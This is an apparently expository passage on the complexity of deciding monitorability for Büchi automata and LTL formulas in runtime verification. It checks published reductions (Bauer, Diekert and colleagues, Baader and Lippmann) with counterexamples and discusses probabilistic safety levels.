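From t, B accepts every word. From r, it accepts exactly the words with infinitely many #'s, because r and s form the two-state automaton for GF b with # in place of b. The construction adds three states and |Q| + 3(|Σ| + 1) transitions, where Q is the state set of the completed N, so it takes polynomial time.

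Suppose first that N is universal. An infinite word without # has a run that stays among the states of N, all of which are accepting in B. If an infinite word contains #, let u be the part before the first #. N accepts u, so some run on u ends in an accepting state of N, and reading # then moves the run to t. So B accepts every infinite word, and its language is monitorable.

Now suppose N rejects some word u. Because N is complete, it has runs on u, but they all end in non-accepting states, so every run of B is in r after u#. Whatever finite word v comes next, B accepts if v is followed by # forever and rejects if v is followed by some letter of Σ repeated forever. No extension of u# is therefore a good or bad prefix, which makes u# ugly and the language non-monitorable.

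B is thus monitorable if and only if N is universal. Deciding universality is PSPACE-hard, so deciding monitorability is too. The subset search puts the problem in PSPACE, so it is PSPACE-complete.

### An automaton that misses one word

The following automaton over {a, b} starts in "start" and accepts every finite word except ab. The last column gives the transitions that the reduction adds.

| State | Accepting in N | On a | On b | On # |
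|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | yes | one | rest | t |
| one | yes | rest | miss | t |
| miss | no | rest | rest | r |
| rest | yes | rest | rest | t |

With r, s and t, the NBA has seven states. Only the word ab leads to "miss", so ab# leads to r and is an ugly prefix. ab alone is not ugly, because appending a# leads through "rest" to t and gives a good prefix. All ugly prefixes begin with ab#. The NBA rejects exactly the infinite words that begin with ab# and contain only finitely many #'s.

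This N is deterministic, so every set in the subset search contains a single state. Nondeterminism can make the search much longer. For example, an automaton over the single letter a can consist of four separate cycles of 2, 3, 5 and 7 states, each with one initial state. In each cycle, every state is accepting except the last one before the cycle returns to its start. The cycle of length p then rejects aᵐ exactly when m + 1 is divisible by p. The whole automaton rejects aᵐ only if all four cycles do, so m + 1 must be divisible by 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 = 210. The shortest word this 17-state automaton rejects therefore has 209 letters.

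The reduction turns this into an NBA with 20 states whose shortest ugly prefix is 209 a's followed by #. Adding a cycle of 11 states raises the prefix length from 210 to 2,310. With larger alphabets, the shortest missing word can be exponentially long in the number of states. Even the shortest ugly prefix can therefore be too long to write down and check, so the subset search builds each path letter by letter without storing it.

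### Variants of the problem that are just as hard

B has no bad prefix, because it accepts any finite word followed by # forever. Monitorability is therefore PSPACE-hard even for NBAs already known to define liveness properties.

Diekert and colleagues use nearly the same automaton to show that liveness is PSPACE-hard to decide. In the notation used here, it is enough to make r non-accepting. If N rejects u, then B accepts nothing after u#, so u# is a bad prefix instead of an ugly one. The language is now monitorable whether or not N is universal, since the first # always gives a verdict, but it is live only if N is universal. For liveness, each set can be tested for emptiness in polynomial time, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding the right set among exponentially many.

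Weak monitorability, which requires only one good or bad prefix, is no easier for NBAs. It is in PSPACE because the subset search has to start only from I, not from every reachable set. For the lower bound, we can adapt another construction by Grosen and colleagues, which reduces from the problem of whether an NBA A accepts every infinite word. They add a letter # that takes every state back to the initial states, so a run can restart at any time, and a two-state component that accepts all words with infinitely many #'s.

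If A accepts every infinite word over its alphabet, the new automaton accepts every infinite word over the larger alphabet. If A misses some infinite word w, then for every finite word u the new automaton rejects u#w and accepts u followed by # forever, so its language has no good or bad prefix. This reduction proves PSPACE-hardness for both weak and classical monitorability. The accepting states must be those of A plus the one that the component visits on each #. The published text instead makes all states of A accepting, but then the new automaton would accept every word whenever A is complete, and the reduction would fail.

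The same constructions are behind the undecidability result for nondeterministic timed automata, because universality is already undecidable for them.

### Checking Bauer's reduction

Bauer announced PSPACE-completeness for Büchi automata in 2010, using another reduction from the same universality problem. The theorem is true, but this reduction does not prove it. The automaton that rejects only the word ab is a counterexample to the reduction.

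Bauer makes two copies of the alphabet of N. For {a, b} the copies are Σ₁ = {a₁, b₁} and Σ₂ = {a₂, b₂}. Let N₁ be the set of words that N accepts, written in the letters of Σ₁, and N₂ the same set written in the letters of Σ₂. The constructed NBA accepts an infinite word over all four letters if we can cut the word into infinitely many finite blocks in at least one of these ways:

- every block ends with a word from N₁;
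- every block ends with a word from N₂;
- every block ends with a word from N₁ followed by one from N₂, or the other way round.

The last option is redundant. Each of its blocks contains a word from N₁, so moving the cuts to the ends of those words gives blocks of the first kind. Bauer claims that the NBA is monitorable if and only if N accepts every finite word.

Now let N be the automaton that accepts everything except ab. It accepts the one-letter words a and b, so N₁ contains a₁ and b₁, and N₂ contains a₂ and b₂. Every infinite word over the four letters contains infinitely many letters from Σ₁ or infinitely many from Σ₂. If it contains infinitely many from Σ₁, we cut it after each of them, and every block ends with a₁ or b₁. Otherwise we do the same with Σ₂. The NBA therefore accepts every infinite word and is monitorable, even though N rejects ab.

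The proof goes wrong in constructing a rejected word. Given a word that N misses, Bauer repeats its copy in Σ₁ forever, with one additional letter after each copy, and concludes that the NBA rejects the result. For ab, one such word is a₁b₁a₂a₁b₁a₂…. We can cut this word after each a₁ instead of after a₁b₁, which is not in N₁. The blocks are then a₁, b₁a₂a₁, b₁a₂a₁ and so on, all ending with a₁. The letter # in the later reductions prevents this by marking the end of u, so that the automaton has to accept or reject u as a whole.

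The counterexample generalizes. No finite prefix affects whether the NBA accepts an infinite word, so the language has only one residual and is monitorable only if it contains every word or none. Bauer separately handles the case in which N accepts nothing, so in the remaining cases the language is monitorable only if it contains every word. If N accepts the empty word, a block may end anywhere, and the NBA accepts everything. If N accepts all one-letter words, the argument above applies. Otherwise N rejects the empty word and some letter x, and the NBA rejects x₁x₂x₁x₂…, in which no two neighbouring letters come from the same copy.

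The constructed NBA is therefore monitorable exactly when N accepts the empty word or all one-letter words. We can check this in polynomial time by running N on the |Σ| + 1 words of length at most one, so the reduction could prove PSPACE-hardness only if P = PSPACE.

Bauer's proof of membership in PSPACE also has a gap. To check whether a prefix can still become good, the procedure uses a nondeterministic automaton that accepts every word that satisfies the property or has a bad prefix, but it tracks only one state at a time, which is the error described at the beginning of this section. On the combined automaton that accepts every word, the procedure can follow the run into "off", find nothing there that allows a good prefix, and wrongly report the property as non-monitorable. Tracking the whole set of states, as the subset search does, closes the gap.

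### The proofs that hold

*On distributed monitoring of asynchronous systems* (Diekert and Muscholl, 2012) studies monitors that are distributed over the same processes as the system they observe. If two actions involve different processes, their order does not matter, so a run is a partial order of actions instead of a word. The paper proves hardness for ordinary Büchi automata, using the new letter and the three new states, and proves the upper bound in the more general distributed setting. If there is only one process, all actions have a fixed order, and the upper-bound proof becomes a form of the subset search that considers only prefixes ending in one chosen letter. This restriction is harmless because any prefix can be extended by that letter.

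In the 2012 reduction, s is accepting instead of r. After a missing word and the new letter, the automaton accepts every continuation except those that end with the new letter repeated forever. The reduction still works because no finite continuation determines whether the word will end that way. The 2015 note by Diekert and colleagues credits the monitorability result to the 2012 paper and adapts its proof. It makes r accepting so that one diagram can serve for both liveness and monitorability, and it states the subset search directly for infinite words.

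Both proofs omit a condition that Grosen and colleagues state: N must be complete. Suppose N has the alphabet {a, c} and a single accepting state with a loop on a and no transition on c. N is not universal because it does not accept the word c. Without a sink state, the constructed NBA has no run on any word with a c before the first #, so every such word is a bad prefix rather than the start of an ugly one. A word of a's becomes a good prefix when # is appended. The language is therefore monitorable even though N is not universal. Adding a sink state to make N complete before the construction repairs the reduction.

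The 2015 note also says that the constructed automaton accepts every infinite word if N is universal. This is not quite right, because the note leaves the states of N non-accepting, so the automaton rejects every word that never contains the new letter. The language is still monitorable, since any prefix without the new letter becomes good as soon as that letter arrives. Diekert and Muscholl made this same argument in 2012. The note's claim becomes true if all the states of N are made accepting, as in the 2025 version.

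In their hardness proof, Grosen and colleagues credit the theorem to the 2012 paper and the reduction to the 2015 note, but in their survey of related work they mention only the note. Neither they nor the 2015 note cites Bauer's 2010 paper.

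## Why was the problem thought PSPACE-complete for LTL, and where does the proof fail?

The subset search also works for LTL, because every formula has an equivalent nondeterministic Büchi automaton (NBA). But this NBA can be exponentially larger than the formula, so memory polynomial in the size of the NBA can be exponential in the length of the formula. In 2010 Bauer claimed that polynomial memory is enough anyway, and that monitorability is PSPACE-complete for formulas, as it is for NBAs.

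This was reasonable to expect, because satisfiability, the question of whether any infinite word satisfies a formula, raises the same difficulty and is in PSPACE. The usual algorithm looks for a reachable accepting cycle in the NBA without constructing the whole NBA. A state of the NBA is essentially a set of subformulas, which takes about n bits for a formula with n subformulas. The search stores only the current state, the accepting state it has to return to and a step counter, and it computes transitions from the formula as needed. It therefore uses memory proportional to n, even though the NBA can have about 2ⁿ states.

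If monitorability behaved the same way, checking it would be no harder than checking whether a formula defines a safety property, which is also PSPACE-complete. Bauer drew this conclusion and expected it to lead to faster tests than building a monitor, for which Bauer's paper gives a doubly exponential memory bound.

### Bauer's argument

The proof uses a tableau, a graph whose nodes are sets of subformulas of φ and their negations. For every subformula ψ, a node contains either ψ or ¬ψ, and the choices must be logically consistent. Each node thus describes one step of a run by listing which subformulas hold there. An edge leads from c to d if the two descriptions fit together:

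- Xψ is in c exactly when ψ is in d.
- μ U ν is in c exactly when ν is in c, or μ is in c and μ U ν is in d.

Let L(q) be the set of infinite words that satisfy every formula in the node q. Bauer's procedure looks for evidence that φ is non-monitorable:

1. Start at a node that contains φ in the tableau of φ, and at a node that contains ¬φ in the tableau of ¬φ.
2. Guess a finite word u letter by letter and follow one path for u in each tableau, storing only the current pair of nodes (q, q′).
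3. At some point, stop and test whether L(q) and L(q′) are both live.
4. If they are, answer "non-monitorable".

The argument starts from the fact that a prefix u is ugly exactly when the residuals of φ and ¬φ after u are both live. According to Bauer's Lemmas 1 and 2, which carry this over to single nodes, φ is non-monitorable if and only if some finite word leads to a pair of nodes with live languages. Storing a pair takes a number of bits proportional to n. If the liveness test also runs in polynomial memory, so does the whole procedure, and Savitch's theorem then puts the problem in PSPACE.

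### Why the search never finds a live node

Lemma 2 is correct. If u leads to q, every word in L(q) is a continuation of u that satisfies φ, so L(q) is a subset of the residual of φ. Any set that contains a live language is live, and the same argument applies to q′ and ¬φ. A pair of live nodes would therefore prove that u is ugly.

Lemma 1 is the converse, and GF b refutes it. Its tableau has five satisfiable nodes:

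| Node | b holds now | b holds now or later | b holds infinitely often | A bad prefix of L(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | ∅ |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | {b} |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | ∅ |
| 4 | no | yes | no | {b} |
| 5 | no | no | no | {b} |

For any finite word u, paths that start at a node containing GF b can end in node 1 or node 2. The residual after u is therefore the union of L(1) and L(2), which is GF b and so is live. But neither language is live on its own. Node 1 requires b at the next step, so any letter without b is a bad prefix. Node 2 excludes b at the next step, so the letter {b} is a bad prefix. Similarly, the union of L(3), L(4) and L(5) is the complement, the live property that b holds only finitely often, but none of the three languages is live on its own.

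The procedure therefore finds no pair of live nodes and classifies GF b as monitorable. This contradicts an earlier remark in Bauer's paper, which gives formulas of the form GFψ as examples of non-monitorable formulas.

The same thing happens with every other formula. If φ contains a proposition p, every node contains p or ¬p, so every node's language has a bad prefix of length one. If φ contains no propositions, it is equivalent to true or to false, so every node the search can reach in one of the two tableaux has an empty language. The test in step 3 therefore never succeeds, and the procedure, taken literally, classifies every LTL formula as monitorable.

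The proof mistakenly swaps two quantifiers. If no extension of u is a bad prefix, then for every finite word v, some node reached on u allows v. Lemma 1 needs a single node that allows every v. For GF b, node 1 allows the words that begin with b and node 2 allows the rest.

A correct search has to keep track of all the nodes that u can lead to, as the subset search does. There may be up to 2ⁿ of them, so recording which ones are present takes up to 2ⁿ bits, instead of the n bits that identify a single node. The search therefore loses the space saving that puts satisfiability in PSPACE.

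### The missing liveness test

Step 3 has a separate problem. Bauer takes the liveness test from Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper's *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions* (2001), which studies a more general notion called relative liveness. A property is a relative liveness property of a system if every finite run of the system can continue to an infinite run of the system that satisfies the property.

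Their example is a server that answers a request with a result if its resource is free and with a rejection if the resource is locked. The property "infinitely many results" fails on a run in which the resource stays locked forever. But if the server can always free the resource, any finite run can continue with infinitely many results, so the property is a relative liveness property of the server. For a system that can produce every word in Σ^ω, relative liveness is the same as ordinary liveness.

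Theorem 4.6 of their paper puts relative liveness in PSPACE for NBAs and for LTL formulas. The proof uses a lemma that, for ordinary liveness, reduces the question to whether every finite word is a prefix of some infinite word with the property. For an NBA, we can answer this by removing the dead states, making all remaining states accepting, and testing whether the resulting automaton accepts every finite word. This last test is the universality problem from the previous section, which is in PSPACE.

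For LTL formulas, Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper add that one can build the automaton in PSPACE. Polynomial working memory is enough to write out the states and transitions one at a time, but the automaton can be exponentially large, and the universality test needs memory polynomial in the size of the automaton.

Checking satisfiability takes less space because the algorithm only has to follow one run. To decide universality on finite words, the algorithm has to check whether some word has no run, so it must follow every run at once and store a whole set of states.

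The safety test stays in PSPACE because it never needs to track such a set. A formula φ fails to define a safety property exactly when some infinite word violates φ even though every finite prefix of that word can be extended to satisfy φ. Removing the dead states from an NBA for φ and making all other states accepting gives an automaton that recognizes the words whose prefixes can all be extended this way. The test only has to find one word accepted by both this automaton and an NBA for ¬φ, so it follows one run in each.

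This takes little computation because negating φ gives an automaton for its complement with no extra work. Deciding liveness would require the complement of the set of words whose prefixes can all be extended to words satisfying φ, which negating φ does not provide.

Diekert and colleagues prove that deciding liveness for LTL is EXPSPACE-complete, so no algorithm for it runs in polynomial space. Bauer's method therefore cannot be fixed by a more careful proof. This does not prove that monitorability is outside PSPACE, because another algorithm might decide monitorability without being able to decide liveness in general.

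### Who rejected the proofs

Baader and Lippmann (2014) rejected both proofs in two footnotes to *Runtime Verification Using a Temporal Description Logic Revisited*. They wrote that Bauer's proof of the PSPACE upper bound "actually does not go through", and they said the same about the liveness proof by Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper. Neither footnote identifies the faulty step. As far as Baader and Lippmann knew, PSPACE was the only lower bound for either problem, and it was open whether the EXPSPACE upper bound was tight.

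In their 2015 note, Diekert and colleagues call the PSPACE claim for liveness wrong and describe the complexity of LTL monitorability as "wide open". In the acknowledgments, they thank Bauer for telling them in June 2012 that the published PSPACE proofs for LTL liveness were not convincing. So two years after publishing the theorem, Bauer doubted a result its proof depends on.

### An algorithm with exponential memory

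Tracking all the nodes gives a correct algorithm, and the tableau makes it simpler than the general search on NBAs. Every infinite word makes each subformula either true or false, so it belongs to L(q) for exactly one satisfiable node q. For a finite word u, let S be the set of satisfiable nodes reachable from nodes containing φ by reading u. If a continuation w belongs to L(q), then uw satisfies φ exactly when q is in S. This holds because the letter at each step and the subformulas true at the next step determine which subformulas are true at the current step. Working backwards through u from q therefore determines whether φ holds at the start.

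So u is a bad prefix when S is empty, and a good prefix when S contains all satisfiable nodes. Unlike the search on NBAs, this search needs no universality test. The formula is monitorable if and only if every reachable set has a path to the empty set or to the set of all satisfiable nodes. For GF b, S contains nodes 1 and 2 after every finite word, which is neither of those sets, so every finite word is ugly.

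A formula with n subformulas has at most 2ⁿ nodes, so each set takes at most 2ⁿ bits. There can be 2^(2ⁿ) different sets, too many to store, but the halving method from the previous section tests reachability without storing them all. It recurses up to 2ⁿ levels deep and keeps three sets at each level, using at most 3 · 4ⁿ bits. For n = 10 that is about 400 kilobytes, although there can be about 10³⁰⁸ different sets. For n = 20 it is about 400 gigabytes.

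We can enumerate the sets and test paths between them in this much memory, plus smaller terms. The ordinary PSPACE algorithm determines which nodes are satisfiable. Monitorability for LTL is therefore in EXPSPACE.

Baader and Lippmann obtain the same upper bound by generating only the parts of the monitor that a reachability test needs at any moment. Diekert and colleagues obtain it by applying their result for Büchi automata to the exponentially large NBA. Baader and Lippmann's result is slightly more general because it also covers past operators, such as "at the previous step" and "since". The 2015 note covers only future operators, and Bollig states the bound with that restriction.

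### The lower bound and its repair

Bauer's proof of PSPACE-hardness for LTL reduces from satisfiability. Given a formula φ, it constructs

G a ∨ GF(a′ ∧ φ),

where a′ is a new proposition. If φ is unsatisfiable, only G a remains, which is a safety property and therefore monitorable. If φ is satisfiable, Bauer argues that GF(a′ ∧ φ) has neither good nor bad prefixes. Once a has failed, the outcome depends only on that part, so the whole formula would be non-monitorable.

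The second half of the argument fails for φ = ¬p ∧ XGp, which requires p to be false now and true at every later step. The run ∅{p}{p}{p}… satisfies φ, but no run can satisfy it at more than one step, because once φ holds, p is true at every later step. GF(a′ ∧ φ) is therefore unsatisfiable, so the constructed formula is equivalent to G a, which is monitorable even though φ is satisfiable. Bauer's earlier remark that GFψ is non-monitorable unless ψ is true or false has the same flaw, since GFφ is unsatisfiable and therefore monitorable.

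The reduction should require φ only once. One way to do this is to evaluate φ on a finite part of the run and end that part with a marker, much as the letter # does in the reduction for automata. On a finite word, Xψ requires that there is a next step, μ U ν requires ν to hold before the word ends, and Gψ requires ψ to hold until the end. Let h and c be new propositions. After writing F and G in terms of U, we construct a formula φʰ from φ by making two replacements throughout:

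- Xψ becomes X(¬h ∧ ψ).
- μ U ν becomes (¬h ∧ μ) U (¬h ∧ ν).

If h does not hold at the first step but holds later, φʰ holds exactly when the finite word before the first h satisfies φ. The reduction produces the formula

¬h ∧ F h ∧ φʰ ∧ GF c,

whose length is proportional to that of φ. Suppose a non-empty finite word u satisfies φ. After u{h}, the first three parts are true whatever follows, and only GF c is undecided. No finite continuation can decide it, so u{h} is ugly and the formula is non-monitorable. If no finite word satisfies φ, no run satisfies the constructed formula. Every finite word, including the empty one, is then a bad prefix, and the formula is monitorable.

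The formula that defeats Bauer's reduction causes no trouble here. The finite word ∅{p} satisfies ¬p ∧ XGp, so ∅{p}{h} is an ugly prefix.

We still have to show that satisfiability on finite words is PSPACE-hard. As in the hardness proof for universality, we can write a run of a machine with m memory cells as a finite word. An LTL formula of length polynomial in m can require that the first memory contents are correct, that each cell changes according to the machine's rules, and that the last contents are accepting. The formula compares a cell with its neighbourhood one machine step later by nesting X about m times. Some finite word satisfies this formula exactly when the machine has a successful run.

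Ordinary satisfiability, which Baader and Lippmann give as the source of the lower bound without spelling out a reduction, works as well. With a new proposition r, the formula

F(r ∧ X(φ ∧ G¬r))

requires r to occur for a last time and φ to hold from the next step on. If φ is unsatisfiable, so is this formula, and it is monitorable. If φ is satisfiable, we can extend any finite word with {r} and a run that satisfies φ and never contains r, which makes the formula true. We can also extend it with {r} forever, which makes the formula false. Every finite word is then ugly. Since the formula has no good or bad prefix at all in this case, the reduction also proves PSPACE-hardness for weak monitorability.

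These reductions also fill a small gap in the 2015 note, which presents both LTL bounds as direct consequences of its theorem for Büchi automata. The upper bound follows directly because we can translate a formula into an automaton. To transfer the lower bound, we would have to translate automata into short formulas, but some NBAs have no equivalent LTL formula. A standard example is an NBA for "p holds at every second step", with no restriction on the steps in between.

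One of Bauer's conclusions still holds with the repaired lower bound. Unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time test on the text of a formula separates the monitorable formulas from the rest.

### Why some monitors are doubly exponential

An LTL formula can require a monitor far larger than an equivalent NBA. Baader and Lippmann prove this in their Proposition 2.8, using a family of languages from a 2010 paper by Kupferman and Rosenberg. For each n, the language is built from blocks of n letters, where the i-th letter is either aᵢ or bᵢ, so there are 2ⁿ different blocks. A run in the language consists of a list of blocks separated by #, then a marker, written @ here, then a repeat of one of the listed blocks, and then # forever.

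For n = 2, the run

# a₁a₂ # b₁b₂ # @ b₁b₂ # # # …

belongs to the language. If the block after @ were a₁b₂, the run would not belong to it, because a₁b₂ is not in the list.

A formula can express this condition without naming all the blocks. It selects one # in the list and compares the block after it with the final block one position at a time. For position i, the comparison is

((s U aᵢ) ∧ F(@ ∧ F aᵢ)) ∨ ((s U bᵢ) ∧ F(@ ∧ F bᵢ)),

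where s stands for ¬# ∧ ¬@ and keeps the left-hand search inside the selected block. Each position adds a fixed number of symbols. Kupferman and Rosenberg give formulas for the complete languages, including the required format, whose length grows linearly with n.

A monitor reads the run from left to right, so when it reaches @, it has not yet read the block that follows. Its state after reading @ must therefore record exactly which blocks have occurred. Suppose two lists with different sets of blocks led to the same state, and let w be a block that occurs only in the first list. After the first list followed by @w#, the run can still satisfy the formula by continuing with # forever, so the correct output is "?". After the second list followed by @w#, the formula is already false, so the correct output is ⊥. But the monitor would be in the same state in both cases and would give the same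 output. Since there are 2ⁿ blocks, it needs a different state for each of their 2^(2ⁿ) subsets.

| n | Possible blocks | States a monitor needs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart had claimed a doubly exponential lower bound in 2011, citing a theorem by Kupferman and Vardi. Baader and Lippmann checked the theorem and found that it gives only 2^(2^√n). For n = 25, the older bound is about 4.3 billion states, while the new one has about ten million digits. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018), which constructs monitors for a variant of LTL with more than two truth values, treats the doubly exponential bound for LTL as tight.

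Any algorithm that writes out a complete monitor therefore takes doubly exponential time on these formulas. Deciding whether they are monitorable is easy, however. In Baader and Lippmann's encoding, each of the symbols aᵢ, bᵢ, # and @ is a proposition, and exactly one proposition holds at each step of a run in the language. Appending the letter ∅, in which no proposition holds, turns any finite word into a bad prefix, so the formulas are monitorable for every n.

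If the monitor may miss verdicts, three states are enough for these formulas. More generally, Diekert and colleagues show that if some finite word of length k can never occur in a run that satisfies the property, a monitor with k + 2 states is enough to establish monitorability.

The search above needs exponential memory because of the complete monitor's size: recording which of 2^(2ⁿ) sets the search has reached takes 2ⁿ bits. But a lower bound for the decision problem would have to cover every algorithm, including those that look for an ugly prefix without tracking the monitor's state.

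## What stands between the PSPACE lower bound and the EXPSPACE upper bound?

A 2016 theorem about the probability that a random run has a bad prefix implies that LTL monitorability is in PSPACE. A short direct argument about pairs of tableau nodes gives the same bound. Either argument, combined with the PSPACE-hardness proof from the previous section, shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete. The published literature on monitorability has not narrowed the gap for LTL since 2015. Bollig's lecture notes of April 2026 repeat the two bounds from the 2015 note, and searches up to December 2026 found no later paper or computer-found proof that addresses the gap.

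Both arguments are inferences from published results. No paper found so far gives a valid proof of the conclusion, so the full steps appear below, after the result that made a much higher complexity seem plausible.

### Deciding liveness takes exponential memory

The closest solved problem is deciding whether an LTL formula defines a liveness property, meaning that it has no bad prefix. Anca Muscholl and Igor Walukiewicz proved in 2012 that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, but the proof first appeared in the 2015 note by Diekert and colleagues. Kupferman and Vardi (2015), in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*, proved the same theorem independently. (This is Gal Vardi, not the Moshe Vardi with whom Kupferman had earlier studied good and bad prefixes.) Kupferman and Vardi were interested in model checking, where engineers prefer finite counterexamples to infinite ones.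 A finite execution can prove that a system violates a property only if the property has a bad prefix.

The upper bound is easier to prove. The search from the previous section tracks sets of tableau nodes in exponential memory, and for liveness it only has to check whether it can reach the empty set. For the lower bound, Diekert and colleagues take any machine that uses exponential memory and any input, and construct an LTL formula that is live exactly when the machine rejects the input. An algorithm for liveness could then solve every problem in EXPSPACE.

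Let the machine's tape have 2ᴺ cells, where N is polynomial in the length of the input. A configuration lists the contents of all cells at one moment, and the entry for the cell under the machine's head also records the machine's internal state. To check an entry, it is enough to know the previous configuration's entries for the same cell and its two neighbours.

The proof writes a configuration as a finite word, which Diekert and colleagues call a stamp. Each entry is followed by its cell number in N binary digits, and the word ends with the letter $. For N = 3, an entry y in cell 5 becomes y101, and the configuration takes 8 · 4 + 1 = 33 letters. A history is a sequence of stamps followed by #, in which the first stamp encodes the correct starting configuration and the last contains the accepting state. The steps in between need not follow the machine's rules.

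The formula sorts runs in this way:

- If a run does not begin with a history, it satisfies the property.
- If it does begin with a history, it satisfies the property only if the rest of the run points to a cell where the history breaks the machine's rules.

A run points to a cell using N additional letters k₁, …, k_N. Digit p of the cell's binary number is 1 if k_p occurs infinitely often and 0 otherwise. For N = 3, a run in which k₁ and k₃ occur infinitely often and k₂ does not points to cell 101, which is cell 5. This run satisfies the property if some stamp in the history has a wrong entry in cell 5.

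Suppose M accepts the input. The history of its accepting computation contains no error, so no continuation can point to one. Every continuation therefore violates the property, so the history is a bad prefix and the property is not live.

Now suppose M rejects the input, and take any finite word u. If u does not contain #, we can continue it with k₁ forever, so the run never completes a history and satisfies the property. If u contains # but does not begin with a history, every continuation satisfies the property. If u begins with a history, that history ends in an accepting configuration that M never reaches on this input, so at least one of its steps is wrong. We can then satisfy the property by continuing u with the letters that spell out the faulty cell, repeated forever. Every finite word can therefore be continued to satisfy the property, so the property is live.

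The pointer must be determined by the letters that occur infinitely often, so that no finite word can fix its value. If the N letters directly after # gave the cell number instead, a run could point to a correct cell and then have no way to satisfy the property. The history followed by that number would be a bad prefix, so the property would not be live even when M rejects.

The infinite pointer also keeps the formula short. A direct comparison of a cell in one stamp with the same cell in the next would have to match two N-digit numbers that lie exponentially far apart. But GF k_p has the same truth value at every step of a run, so the formula can use it as a stored digit. At an entry of the history, the condition that its cell number equals the stored one is

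(X1 ↔ GF k₁) ∧ (XX1 ↔ GF k₂) ∧ … ∧ (Xᴺ1 ↔ GF k_N),

where 1 stands for the letter 1 and ↔ means that both sides have the same truth value. The formula looks for an entry that satisfies this condition, then for one that satisfies it in the next stamp, and checks the second against the first and its neighbours. Diekert and colleagues leave the remaining details as an exercise and put the length of the formula at no more than quadratic in the length of the input.

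Such formulas can have extremely long bad prefixes. With N = 6, the tape has 64 cells, which leaves room for a 60-digit binary counter. A machine that accepts only after the counter has gone through all its values takes about 10¹⁸ steps, and the shortest bad prefix contains a stamp for each step.

### Why this proof does not carry over to monitorability

Testing the same formulas for monitorability does not determine whether M accepts, because the formulas are non-monitorable in either case. Diekert and colleagues show this for rejected inputs in Remark 4 of their note, and their argument extends to accepted ones.

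Their argument uses a forged history of two stamps. The first encodes the starting configuration, with the head on cell 1. The second is identical except that the accepting state appears in cell 1, as if the machine had accepted after one step. If the machine does not accept in one step, cell 1 contains an error. The last cell contains no error, because it and its neighbourhood are blank in both stamps.

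The forged history is an ugly prefix because, after it and any further finite word v, the run can still either satisfy or violate the property. If every later letter is k_N, the run points to cell 1, where there is an error, and satisfies the property. If all the letters k₁, …, k_N keep recurring, the run points to the last cell and violates the property.

For inputs that M accepts, the same forged history works if the computation takes more than one step, which we can ensure by adding an idle step at the beginning. Every formula in the construction is therefore non-monitorable, so testing monitorability gives no information about M. The liveness proof relies on a pointer that no finite word can spoil, but no finite word can fix such a pointer either, so the proof does not carry over to monitorability.

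According to Diekert and colleagues, other encodings of exponential-memory machines, including the one by Kupferman and Vardi, don't reveal any hardness for monitorability either. The two questions have different quantifiers. A property fails to be live if

there is a u such that L(u) = ∅,

and it is monitorable if

for every u there is a v such that L(uv) = ∅ or L(uv) = Σ^ω.

A single bad prefix shows that a property is not live, however long that prefix is and even if no other prefix can lead to a verdict. It does almost nothing to establish monitorability, which requires that every prefix can be extended to reach a verdict. The earlier examples cover all four combinations of liveness and monitorability: F done is live and monitorable, GF b is live but not monitorable, G ¬bad is monitorable but not live, and a ∧ XGF b is neither.

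A reduction to monitorability would have to produce formulas with no ugly prefix in one of the two cases. In that case, forged histories would have to lead to a verdict, even though the formula cannot detect the error in them without the infinite pointer.

### What seemed possible in 2015

Diekert and colleagues could not prove any lower bound above PSPACE, and they drew no strong conclusion from this. EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, lies between PSPACE and EXPSPACE. One of the two possible outcomes they name is that LTL monitorability might lie outside EXPTIME without being EXPTIME-hard. In that case, no exponential-time algorithm could decide it, but some problems solvable in exponential time could not be efficiently reduced to it.

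The other possibility is that deciding monitorability is easier than building a monitor. In support of this idea, Diekert and colleagues observed that an automaton for the boundary of L can be far smaller than a monitor, but they had no algorithm that exploits this difference in size.

The same note contains an important ingredient of such an algorithm. As the first section described, a monitorable ω-regular property has a single finite word w such that xw is good or bad for every finite word x. Diekert and colleagues remark that this replaces "for every x there is a w" with "there is one w that works for every x". They compare w to the reset words of automata theory, which take an automaton to the same state from any starting state. However, they apply this idea to the monitor, whose size can be doubly exponential in that of the LTL formula.

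### A route through probability

Kupferman and Vardi noticed that liveness questions about LTL become exponentially easier when "all continuations" is relaxed to "almost all continuations". They call a finite word a probabilistic bad prefix if a random continuation violates the property with probability 1. For example, FG b has no bad prefix, but every finite word is a probabilistic bad prefix for it, because b fails infinitely often in almost every random run. An ω-regular property has a probabilistic bad prefix exactly when a random run satisfies it with probability less than 1, and for LTL this can be tested in PSPACE.

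Faran and Kupferman (2016), in *Spanning the Spectrum from Safety to Liveness*, develop this into a scale. They draw each letter of a run uniformly at random, so that every proposition holds at every step with probability 1/2. The safety level of a property is the probability that a run has a bad prefix, given that it violates the property. If violations have probability zero, they set the level to 0. This gives four classes:

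| Class | Safety level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| safety | 1 (0 for the property that contains every run) | G a |
| almost-safety | 1, but some violating run has no bad prefix | a U b |
| frac-safety | strictly between 0 and 1 | a ∧ FG b |
| liveness | 0 | F a |

The formula a U b requires b to occur at some point and a to hold until then. A run in which a always holds and b never occurs violates the formula but has no bad prefix. Such runs have probability zero, so the safety level is still 1. For a ∧ FG b the level is 1/2, because almost every run violates the formula but only the half that begin without a have a bad prefix.

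For LTL, Faran and Kupferman prove that recognising almost-safety is PSPACE-complete, like recognising safety, while recognising frac-safety and recognising liveness are both EXPSPACE-complete. So deciding whether the safety level is exactly 1 is much easier than deciding whether it is exactly 0.

They also define a property's bounding level as the probability that a random run has a good or a bad prefix. An ω-regular property is monitorable exactly when this level is 1.

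If u is an ugly prefix of length k, a random run begins with u with probability 1/|Σ|ᵏ, and such a run never receives a verdict. The bounding level is therefore less than 1.

Now suppose there is no ugly prefix, and let m be the number of undecided states in the minimal monitor. From each of them, some word of at most m letters leads to a verdict. So a run that is still undecided reaches a verdict within the next m letters with probability at least 1/|Σ|ᵐ. The probability that it is still undecided after jm letters is at most (1 − 1/|Σ|ᵐ)ʲ, which tends to zero as j grows. Almost every run therefore eventually reaches a verdict, and the bounding level is 1.

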